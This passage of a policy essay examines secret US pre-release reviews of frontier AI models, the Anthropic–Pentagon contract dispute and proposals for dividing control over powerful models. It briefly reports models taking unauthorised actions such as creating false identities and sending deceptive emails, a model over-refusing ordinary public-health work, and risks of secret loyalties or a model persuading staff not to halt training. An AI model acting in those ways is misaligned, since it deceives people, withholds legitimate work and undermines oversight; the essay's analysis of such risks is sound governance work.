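Some of the contents leaked almost at once. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*) that a covered model is a closed one (the developer keeps the weights to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework apparently doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Various administration officials, rather than a single agency, would take part in each review. They would keep the models in high-security environments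 and log in detail who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

According to one leaked detail, "employees" would have limited access to the model during the review, but without the text, outsiders can't tell whose employees this means. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes it to mean the lab's own staff. If so, the review also works as an insider control at the company, and for up to a month officials might have freer use of a model than many of the people who built it. The rule might instead apply to government employees.

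**Objections in Congress.** Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, called the decision disappointing. The bill would put oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led framework, and Trahan told Nolan that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". Like Budd, she did not ask the government to stop testing models.

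Smaller companies and developers of open models, which anyone can download, feared that customers would prefer closed models the government had reviewed, even if nobody called the review an approval. Some didn't know whether they could submit their own models. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that officials had generally left such companies out of the discussions. But Forlini (2026), in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists "a variety of smaller companies" at the August meeting, along with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

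Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. Their letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation et al., 2026) accepted that the government might need to withhold some parts. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. Thierer's R Street Institute also signed, and Thierer called the review a "de facto licensing regime".

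### The records request

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request in August for the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the review. On 1 September it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). It wanted a court order by the end of the month, partly because Congress was debating legal protections for a related programme to share information about software flaws, and those protections were due to expire on 30 September.

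On 30 October, officials answered that they had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and were withholding every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government claimed three exemptions for it, covering classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal documents such as advice and drafts.

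The claim that the framework was classified is difficult to reconcile with what officials did in August. They had suggested that it was unclassified and had gone through it with staff from several companies. If the whole text was classified then, everyone present needed a clearance. It is more likely that only part of it was classified, or that officials classified it later. The claim that it was an internal document also looks weak, because the text was finished and the government had shown it to outsiders. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed his own request and called such final decisions "textbook public records".

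A judge can read the pages in private and decide whether the government must release them. But judges usually defer to agencies on whether releasing information would harm national security, much as they do on clearances. The government had not released the framework in response to the lawsuit by early November, and it appears not to have done so by early December. The public still knows the contents mainly from the August leaks.

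The timing complicates the critics' claim. Officials told CAISI to stop publishing, then declined to publish a framework that the order had not classified. They did not publicly claim that any of the framework was classified until later. By then, they had already used executive discretion to withhold most of the information. Classification made that decision harder to challenge, since a requester now has to persuade a judge to second-guess officials about national security.

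### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, while the lawsuit was under way, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a task force coordinating AI policy. It is called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has 120 days to deliver a report, which would be due in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement.

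Trump said the force would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as AI companies, so it may hear from more people than the framework's designers did. But its membership brings together powers that could otherwise check each other. Clayton's office issues the guidelines for security clearances, so if labs ever required clearances, the official who coordinates AI policy would also set the standard for who may work in them. A small lab that suspected favouritism might well complain to Ferguson's commission, which enforces competition law.

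The Justice Department set up its own task force in October as its main point of contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes a memorandum under which, if the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they want to open an AI case and before they seek charges. This is a sensible way to stop two offices from pursuing the same hacker, but it also means political appointees could learn early of an investigation into someone close to the administration.

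On 3 December members of Clayton's force met six firms that had signed a voluntary safety accord in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the firms agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January. The White House announced these dates, so it is evidently willing to tell the public how companies will monitor their models. However, the auditors will not examine what officials do with the models they review.

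### What needs to stay secret

The case for secrecy is clearest for the tests themselves. Suppose a benchmark requires a model to break into a copy of a power company's control system through an unfixed flaw. Anyone who reads the test learns about the flaw and perhaps how to exploit it. Developers could also train their models on published questions, and the scores would then be a poor measure of what the models can do.

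Someone could argue for keeping more than the tests secret. A foreign intelligence service that knew which models were under review, when they arrived and who had access could plan a theft for the weeks when government computers held a copy. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive model data in federal systems creates a target. A voluntary scheme also depends on companies' trust, and companies may share less with a government that might publish what they provide.

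These are good reasons to hide locations, schedules and unreleased products, but they don't explain why all seven pages of the framework have to be secret. A document that short is unlikely to contain test questions, and officials could black out anything about storage. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The evidence so far supports him, though the unpublished text could justify withholding more.

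| Information | Best reason for secrecy | What the government could publish safely |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and attack methods | Attackers could copy them and developers could train for them | The kinds of skill the tests cover |
| The threshold | A developer could hold a model just below it | A description in words, without the score |
| Procedure and legal authority | Officials may still be revising them | The current version, with its date |
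| Trusted partners | Thieves would know whom to attack | The selection rules now, and names after public release |
| Results | They could point attackers to an unfixed weakness | A summary once the weakness is fixed |

The results are the most contested item. Criminals can learn even from a summary which model is worth stealing. But companies already advertise their models' abilities, and the British government's AI Security Institute has shown that a summary can be useful. Nolan reports that the institute found two American models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its tests, including creating false identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute named the models and described what they did, which is enough for a customer to judge the risk without learning how to repeat an attack.

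Secrecy also makes flaws in the tests harder to find, because outside scientists often catch mistakes in other people's benchmarks. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books the right flight but makes a serious mistake in the process. A test that checks only the booking would pass the agent. If the NSA's benchmark has a similar flaw, few people have the access needed to notice it. The agency could reduce this risk by letting cleared scientists from outside government examine the tests.

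In *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret*, Americans for Responsible Innovation compares the review with bank regulation and argues that outside auditors have to know what counts as a violation. The comparison also supports some secrecy, since American bank examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential. But a bank can read the rules before it opens, and so can its rivals and customers. RUSI makes a similar contrast with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law.

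### Who could detect favouritism or misuse

There is no public evidence that an official has favoured a company or misused a model under review, but either would be difficult to spot. Officials could finish one lab's review in five days and take the full 30 over a competitor's, giving the first lab a 25-day head start. They could also steer early access to a bank or power company with friends in the White House. RUSI notes that trusted partner status could be commercially valuable, so companies have a reason to compete for it and officials could trade it for favours.

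The slower lab would know how long its own review took but might not know how long its rival's took. It could complain, but it would need the same officials' goodwill for its next model. A company that was never invited knows even less, and the order gives that company no right to sue over how officials apply the order.

Misuse of a model would be harder still for outsiders to see. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, and a new model might find previously unknown software flaws. The agency could report them to the manufacturers, or keep some for its own operations, as it did for years with the flaw behind EternalBlue. Trump's order favours repair, since it also created a clearinghouse to find vulnerabilities and coordinate patches. But the framework governing what reviewers may do with a model is unpublished, so outsiders can't tell whether it allows operational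 use during the review. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* raises the worry that governments might use harmful capabilities which companies are still building or testing.

People inside the process are better placed than outsiders to notice misuse. With several offices taking part, one official could notice another delaying a model for no good reason, and the access logs should show who used the model. Log reviews caught some of the NSA employees who spied on their partners. But the leaked accounts don't identify who reads the logs of the model review, and if only the reviewing agencies do, they would be checking themselves.

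An inspector general could read the logs, and the congressional intelligence committees could demand them, even if they contain classified material. Both would need a reason to look, and inspectors general have had reason to be cautious since Trump dismissed some of them in 2025. Most members of Congress don't sit on those committees and have had to rely on letters and newspaper reports, even while they debate whether to write a similar review into law.

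After a model's release, publishing the criteria, the length of the review and the names of trusted partners would let excluded companies and journalists spot suspicious patterns, such as one lab's models always clearing review in a week. Publication would not reveal an official who used a model for his own ends, because that evidence would be in the logs. Someone outside the reviewing agencies would have to read the logs, and the proposals for independent evaluators and several key-holders are meant to provide that outsider.

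## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the Department of War, the renamed Defense Department, disagreed over a model already running on government systems, whereas in the pre-release review officials examine a model that its developer still controls. The department wanted to use the deployed model for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted to rule out two uses. The company was claiming to be a key-holder, a person or body whose consent officials need before using a model in a certain way.

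### The two uses Anthropic refused

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon later got Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Its terms allowed officials to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

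The fullest public account of what happened next is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. She found that the department had not treated the two limits as a security risk. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it had awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

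That autumn, the department discussed adding Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to accept a clause that would let the department and its contractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two limits on different grounds. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons on its own, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he worried that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI makes possible things that "existing law was not written to address". Better models would weaken his argument about weapons but strengthen the one about surveillance law, because a more capable model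 can watch more people.

Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

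### What the designation did

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Department of War and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed this restriction.

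The formal designation of 3 March was narrower and relied on two laws. It barred Anthropic from supplying the department's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and banned contractors from using them in their work for the department, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic estimated that the combined measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

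The department's reasons came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. If true, this would have been a serious insider risk. But Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not dispute, that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. It could not see the department's prompts either. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version.

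Michael made a better point about the negotiations when he said that Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. An officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei had assured the department before the designation that the company did not object.

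The department's conduct made the designation look less like a response to danger. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" in a memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, the NSA, which is part of the department, was using Anthropic's new model Mythos, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

### Two laws and two rulings

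Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March, one for each law. Lin blocked the government's measures later that month and, on 27 August, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. The judges upheld the designation by 2 to 1 on 25 September.

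| | Lin's ruling, 27 August | D.C. Circuit's ruling, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Section 4713, from a 2018 supply-chain law |
| Whom it covers | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does Anthropic fit? | No, because it stated its limits openly and there was no sign that it would sabotage anything | Yes, because it trained Claude not to perform certain tasks |
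| Free speech | Officials punished Anthropic for criticising them | Officials acted because Anthropic refused their contract terms |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to reply first | No violation |
| Result | Set aside the designation and blocked the wider bans | The department may exclude Claude from its supply chain |

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the law without any bad motive. The limits on surveillance and weapons were contract terms, but Claude's training also made it decline some work. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the government, says the court record describes Claude refusing some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence.

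Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" too far, and that the law did not cover a contractor that enforced its restrictions openly. Her objection has some merit, because AI companies commonly train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. If any such training counts as manipulation, a Secretary of War could begin the same process against almost any AI supplier. He would still have to find a significant risk to national security and conclude that milder measures were not reasonably available.

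Both courts can be right about the designation, because they applied different laws. They disagree more directly about free speech. Lin relied on what officials had written at the time, including Michael's complaint that Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the contract terms were the real reason for the designation. The two explanations overlap, because Anthropic used its public statements to defend its position on the contract.

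Neither court decided whether Anthropic's two limits are good policy, or whether the surveillance it refused to support would be lawful. Lin wrote that the department was free to choose another supplier. Katsas held that Hegseth had stayed within his authority and that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job, but that does not settle whether excluding the company was the right decision.

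Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice the law requires, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported on 18 November that the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broad legal question. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

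The request was still pending at that point. Unless a court rules otherwise, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, but it can't enforce Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic.

### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

On 5 June, while both cases were under way, Trump made part of the department's position general policy in NSPM-11, the memorandum that also offered labs help with vetting. Section 2(c) prohibits companies from having the ability to disable or alter, without approval, a system the government depends on. Under section 3(b), agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

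The rule in section 2(c) is a sensible protection against insiders. If a lab could switch off a military system remotely, a disgruntled engineer or a spy with the engineer's password might be able to do it too. On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic had no such control over deployed models, so it could apparently obey this rule and still refuse to sell Claude for mass surveillance.

Trained refusals are harder to classify. A company builds them in before delivery, and the department tests each new model before using it, so the refusals look more like a feature of the product than interference. But if a replacement model declined work that the old one had done, an official could reasonably say that the supplier had altered a system he relied on. This ambiguity matters because, under Section 3(b), a company that disagrees with an agency about what the policy forbids could lose its contracts.

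The rule also has a cost. If an official turned a model against the public, nobody outside the government could switch it off.

### The case for the chain of command

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects when a supplier of critical military technology reserves control over lawful uses of it, because commanders then can't be sure the technology will work when they need it.

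This argument is about democracy as well as reliability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can ban a kind of surveillance or refuse to fund it, but the public has no such power over Amodei. Someone who agrees with both of his limits can still ask why he should set them. His successor, or a new owner, could use the same veto to protect a foreign customer or help a political party. A company head who tried to get his way by withholding a system that soldiers depended on would be an insider misusing his position, just as an official would be.

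Trained refusals also resemble secret loyalties in that both make a model put its developer's wishes ahead of its user's. Anthropic announced its two limits, so those aren't secret, but a buyer can't easily confirm that there are no others. When the D.C. Circuit heard the case in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin answered that every AI model has this problem, so it was no reason to single out Anthropic.

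The government's promise to do only what is lawful has a weak point, because it is partly a promise to follow its own lawyers. When officials want to do something new, those lawyers usually decide first whether the law allows it, often in a classified opinion, and a judge may never consider the question.

### The case for a supplier's refusal

Amodei's argument about surveillance answers this well because it applies when the law does not yet address what the technology can do. If legislators never imagined that a machine could read everything a whole city posts online, the lack of a ban doesn't show that they approved of it. A supplier who refuses in the meantime forces officials to find another way or ask Congress for permission.

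Seventeen former security officials, including Avril Haines, who was Director of National Intelligence under President Biden, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that companies can't keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. They also said the department had announced its decision first and supplied the reasons afterwards.

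There is also a historical case for refusal. Over about three decades, three companies gave millions of private telegrams to the NSA and its predecessors. If one of them had insisted on a warrant, officials would have had to go to a judge, ask Congress for a new power or do without that company's telegrams. Large companies can afford lawyers, and they can complain in public, which an individual clerk would find much harder.

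But a company's refusal is a useful check only if it judges well and holds firm. A business that wants government contracts has good reason to give in, and it has other dealings with the state to worry about, such as the export order that shut down two of Anthropic's models in June. The refusal may also achieve little if another company steps in. Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had its own agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Amodei told his staff that the agreement's safeguards were "safety theater", though he had an interest in criticising a competitor.

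### A test: profiles of protesters

American agencies already buy location data that phone apps have collected. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the department, told a senator in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to restrict such purchases, but the Senate did not. The practice is contested, but officials can plausibly call it lawful.

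Suppose the department wants to combine this data with social media posts to profile 10,000 people who have protested outside military bases. Its lawyers approve because every record came from a willing seller and the aim is to find anyone planning an attack. If each profile took an analyst a day, the job would occupy about 40 analysts for a year, and the department would probably settle for a much shorter list. An AI model might finish the job overnight. Labour costs used to protect most of these people from being profiled, and no law replaces that protection.

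If the chain of command decides, the work goes ahead on the lawyers' advice. That could save lives if one of the protesters has a bomb. The intelligence committees in Congress might hear about it and object. The people profiled would probably never know, and would find it hard to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to surveillance under Section 702 because the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government would intercept their messages. Voters probably wouldn't hear of the programme either, so in practice a few officials and lawyers would make the decision.

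If the department asked Anthropic, the company could refuse on the grounds that this was mass surveillance of Americans. The department might answer that protesters outside bases are a specific group. Officials might then cut the list to the 50 people who had made threats, which would spare the other 9,950. But Anthropic is a poor substitute for a court. It might not be allowed to see the intelligence about the threat, and the protesters would have no more right to be heard by its managers than by the department's lawyers.

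Department officials could run the task without asking Anthropic. Anthropic can't see what they type, so it would learn that they had broken the contract only if somebody told it. A contractual refusal therefore works best when officials respect the contract. It is useful when the law is unclear, but much less useful when officials knowingly break the law, which is when critics of state power would most want it to work.

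A trained refusal would be stronger, because the model would decline the task even if no outsider knew about it. It would also be less precise, so a model that reliably refused to profile protesters might also refuse to profile a terrorist cell. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's ordinary public health work until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a trained refusal is also the kind that can most easily get a supplier excluded.

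The value of either kind depends on whether other companies will do the work. If four others will, one refusal causes the department some delay and embarrassment. If only one company has a model that can do it, its refusal is decisive, and its chief executive has the unaccountable power that Thayer fears. A refusal is therefore easiest to justify when other companies will do the work, which is also when it has the least effect.

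The two sides are closer than their statements suggest. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Amodei offered to help the department replace Claude. A supplier's right to refuse to sell for a stated purpose is worth protecting when it refuses in advance and keeps no control after delivery, because commanders can still buy elsewhere and the public gets a warning. A company that wants officers to call for permission during an operation has a much weaker claim to protection.

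The penalty for refusing matters more than either side's theory. Companies can refuse the department if it will only buy from someone else, but few will if they could lose billions of dollars and the government's goodwill. At the hearing before her ruling, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment, and he would not answer yes or no.

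### What full state custody would change

If the government held the weights, it would not need to ask Anthropic, so Anthropic could not refuse. The request for 10,000 profiles would go to a cleared employee, and the person giving the order could also fire her.

She would know more than Anthropic does now. She could read the prompt and the list of names, and perhaps the lawyers' opinion. But she would be much less free to act on it. Soldiers must disobey a plainly illegal order, but that duty doesn't clearly protect someone who refuses a task the department's lawyers have approved. If she refused, her superior could give the work to a colleague. If the agency revoked her clearance after an individual review, she probably couldn't get a judge to consider whether it was retaliation. She could also go to prison for describing the task to a newspaper.

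Anthropic's dispute was public at almost every stage. Amodei published his reasons and gave interviews, and the government filed its whole record of the decision in open court. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting their competitor. Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit, but Americans learned that their government had insisted on a contract without a ban on mass surveillance. A similar disagreement inside a state project might produce only a classified memorandum.

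Government custody of the model would end the chief executive's veto, an advantage for anyone who fears private power. But someone would still have to decide what the model is trained to refuse. An official could order staff to remove a refusal that got in his way, and the engineers who carried out the order would also hold security clearances and have the same reasons to keep quiet.

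## Plans to divide control among branches of government and outside bodies

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because it was a separate organisation with its own lawyers and customers. Nobody inside a state project would have that independence. Plans for divided control try to restore it by giving several independent parties a share in decisions about a model, or the right to inspect how officials use it. Useful questions for comparing the plans are who must approve a decision, who can inspect the work and who can tell the public. It matters at least as much who appoints these people and who can dismiss them for saying no.

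### A board for a government project

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse considers the case in which the US government runs AGI development directly, without arguing for or against such a project. She wants Congress to create a civilian board of technical experts with power to forbid the project's riskiest steps, such as training a model at a new scale of computing power or letting a finished model do research. The technical teams would first have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. The most consequential steps would need more than a bare majority of the board.

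One of her examples is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees nuclear weapons sites. The President nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Unlike the board she proposes, which could say no, it can only make recommendations.

Her plan makes it much easier to stop work than to restart it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would keep away from the model so that it couldn't persuade him not to act. Longer halts would need approval from progressively more senior people, partly so that a saboteur couldn't hold up the project by pretending to be worried about safety. The President could also order an immediate halt. The teams would have to persuade the board to let them resume.

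An internal audit team would carry out inspections, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan. An employee with a safety concern could have someone else argue it for her anonymously before a panel from outside her chain of command.

The weak point is the board's remit, which is technical safety. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves strategic uses to political leaders and the concentration of power to other researchers. A president who wanted to use a safe and obedient model against his opponents might never need the board's vote. He would need it if the model required access to new data, but the board would then be deciding whether the model would behave as intended, and a model that was good at spying for him would meet that standard.

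### Forethought's consortium and its rules against coups

Forethought has suggested Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. The United States began with 61 per cent of the votes, held through a private company, Comsat. For major decisions it also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 per cent. A later agreement capped any member's share at 40 per cent.

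In an AI consortium like this, the United States could lead and pay for most of the work, but it would need votes from delegates whom only their own governments could dismiss. Those governments would have a stronger position than the partners in Belfield's proposal, who could object or leave but not vote.

However, Comsat also managed the satellites, and votes restrain a manager only if the manager carries them out. Intelsat's members used the system every day, so they would have noticed if the Americans had cut them off. Delegates to an AI consortium would not notice an American official secretly using the model unless they could read the model's logs. They would also need their governments' permission to publish what they found.

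Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup and have auditors check those models for secret loyalties. They say governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to seize power. Developers should also publish what their models can do and what rules they follow, and share the best systems with several independent bodies, so that officials don't outmatch the legislators and judges who oversee them. The researchers would avoid a single project unless another danger made it necessary. These rules would spread power widely without requiring a new body, but most of them need somebody to enforce them.

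### Amodei's principles and the November framework

Two plans from November 2026 leave the models with the companies. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the industry's pace. His company had asked Congress in June to let the government block or delay dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026).

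WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety* reports that government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026) adds that the government could forbid a model's training or internal use as well as its release, and that companies would have to report serious incidents publicly. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help build its successor, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.

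The embedded evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic has begun a voluntary version. The evaluation group METR examined the company's internal data, interviewed its staff and published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. That finding was awkward for a company asking for a slowdown, which suggests that outsiders can publish something useful. But the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that labs are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, because they also have trade secrets to protect.

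The other plan, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), circulated in Washington in mid-November. It carries no author's name, though its wording suggests it came from a politician's office. Federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, with safeguards for each level, much as they already classify nuclear sites and laboratories that handle germs. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI labs, with full access to facilities and models. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks in military AI could face civil penalties.

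The framework does not specify who appoints the examiners, and it gives them no power to block a model. It also limits them to national security and keeps them out of business decisions. An examiner who saw officials using a model to watch protesters might therefore have no authority to act.

Both plans are mainly about controlling companies. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complained that Amodei wrote at length about making AI safe but ignored who would control the regulators with the power to shut it down. This is the relocation objection again, and it is fair when applied to the power to block releases. An official who can stop a release can also favour a friend by letting his model through. The evaluators partly address the objection, since people with an employee's access might see what officials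 ask a lab to do.

| Plan | Who approves | Who inspects | Who can publish | Who appoints or dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | The board, on technical safety | Internal auditors, perhaps a special inspector general | An inspector general, with secrets removed | President nominates and Senate confirms board members |
| Intelsat-style consortium | Member states, by weighted vote | Delegates, if they can see the logs | Member states, if the treaty allows | Each state, for its own delegate |
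| Forethought's rules against coups | No single person, for military AI | Auditors, Congress and courts | Developers | Existing appointment rules |
| Amodei's principles | Government, which could block a model | Agencies, licensed testers and embedded evaluators | Companies, which must report incidents | Agencies license testers, while labs now invite their own evaluators |
| November framework | Nobody has a stated veto | Federal examiners | Agencies publish the hazard scale | No stated rule |

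### Which key-holders a president can dismiss

Inspectors general can demand an agency's records, including secret ones, so they are natural candidates to read a model's logs. But the President can dismiss them. A judge found Trump's dismissals of inspectors general in January 2025 unlawful because he had not given Congress 30 days' notice, but declined to reinstate those who had sued. Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again.

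The Secretary of Defense can also stop his own inspector general from carrying out an investigation that involves intelligence or operational plans if he decides that national security requires it. He can use this power to keep the inspector general away from the logs, though not entirely in secret, because the inspector general must then tell Congress.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism programmes, has shown what a small body can do if it is free to publish. In January 2014 its majority announced that the NSA's collection of phone records lacked an adequate legal basis, more than a year before an appeals court ruled the programme unlawful. In January 2025 Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one person on a board that needs three to conduct official business. A district judge ruled in favour of two of the dismissed members in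 May, but the D.C. Circuit suspended the ruling in July.

Congress has tried to protect other commissioners more firmly. A 1914 law lets a president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that limit in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The Court let him keep her out of office while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*, and when it heard the case in December 2025, most justices seemed inclined to side with him.

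The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is the closest existing body to the board that Hastings-Woodhouse wants. Its members formally have the same protection from removal, but in June 2025 Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, without stating a cause. Anyone designing an AI commission should therefore assume that a president can remove its members at will.

A commission could still be useful under that assumption, depending on how the law treats empty seats. Suppose officials need the commission's consent to loosen a model's limits. The President would gain nothing by dismissing members if a commission without enough members can't consent, but he could remove the obstacle that way if silence counts as consent. He could also appoint friends. That takes longer when the Senate has to confirm them, though recent presidents have often filled such posts temporarily without Senate confirmation.

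### Key-holders outside the executive branch

**Congress.** A president can't dismiss legislators, and they control his budget. From January 2027 Democrats will have majorities in both houses, of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Committees will then have the power to demand documents from a Republican administration and a motive to do it. That motive is weaker when one party holds the presidency and both houses.

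Congress has been badly placed to use its power over AI. In August 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, had to remind the administration to keep Congress "fully apprised" when it uses powers such as export controls (Senator Warner's office, 2026). Senator John Hickenlooper wants a select committee on AI, which could give a few members the expert staff that the old Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, thinks taking the issue away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Some incoming Democratic chairs in the House have lobbied against a similar panel there.

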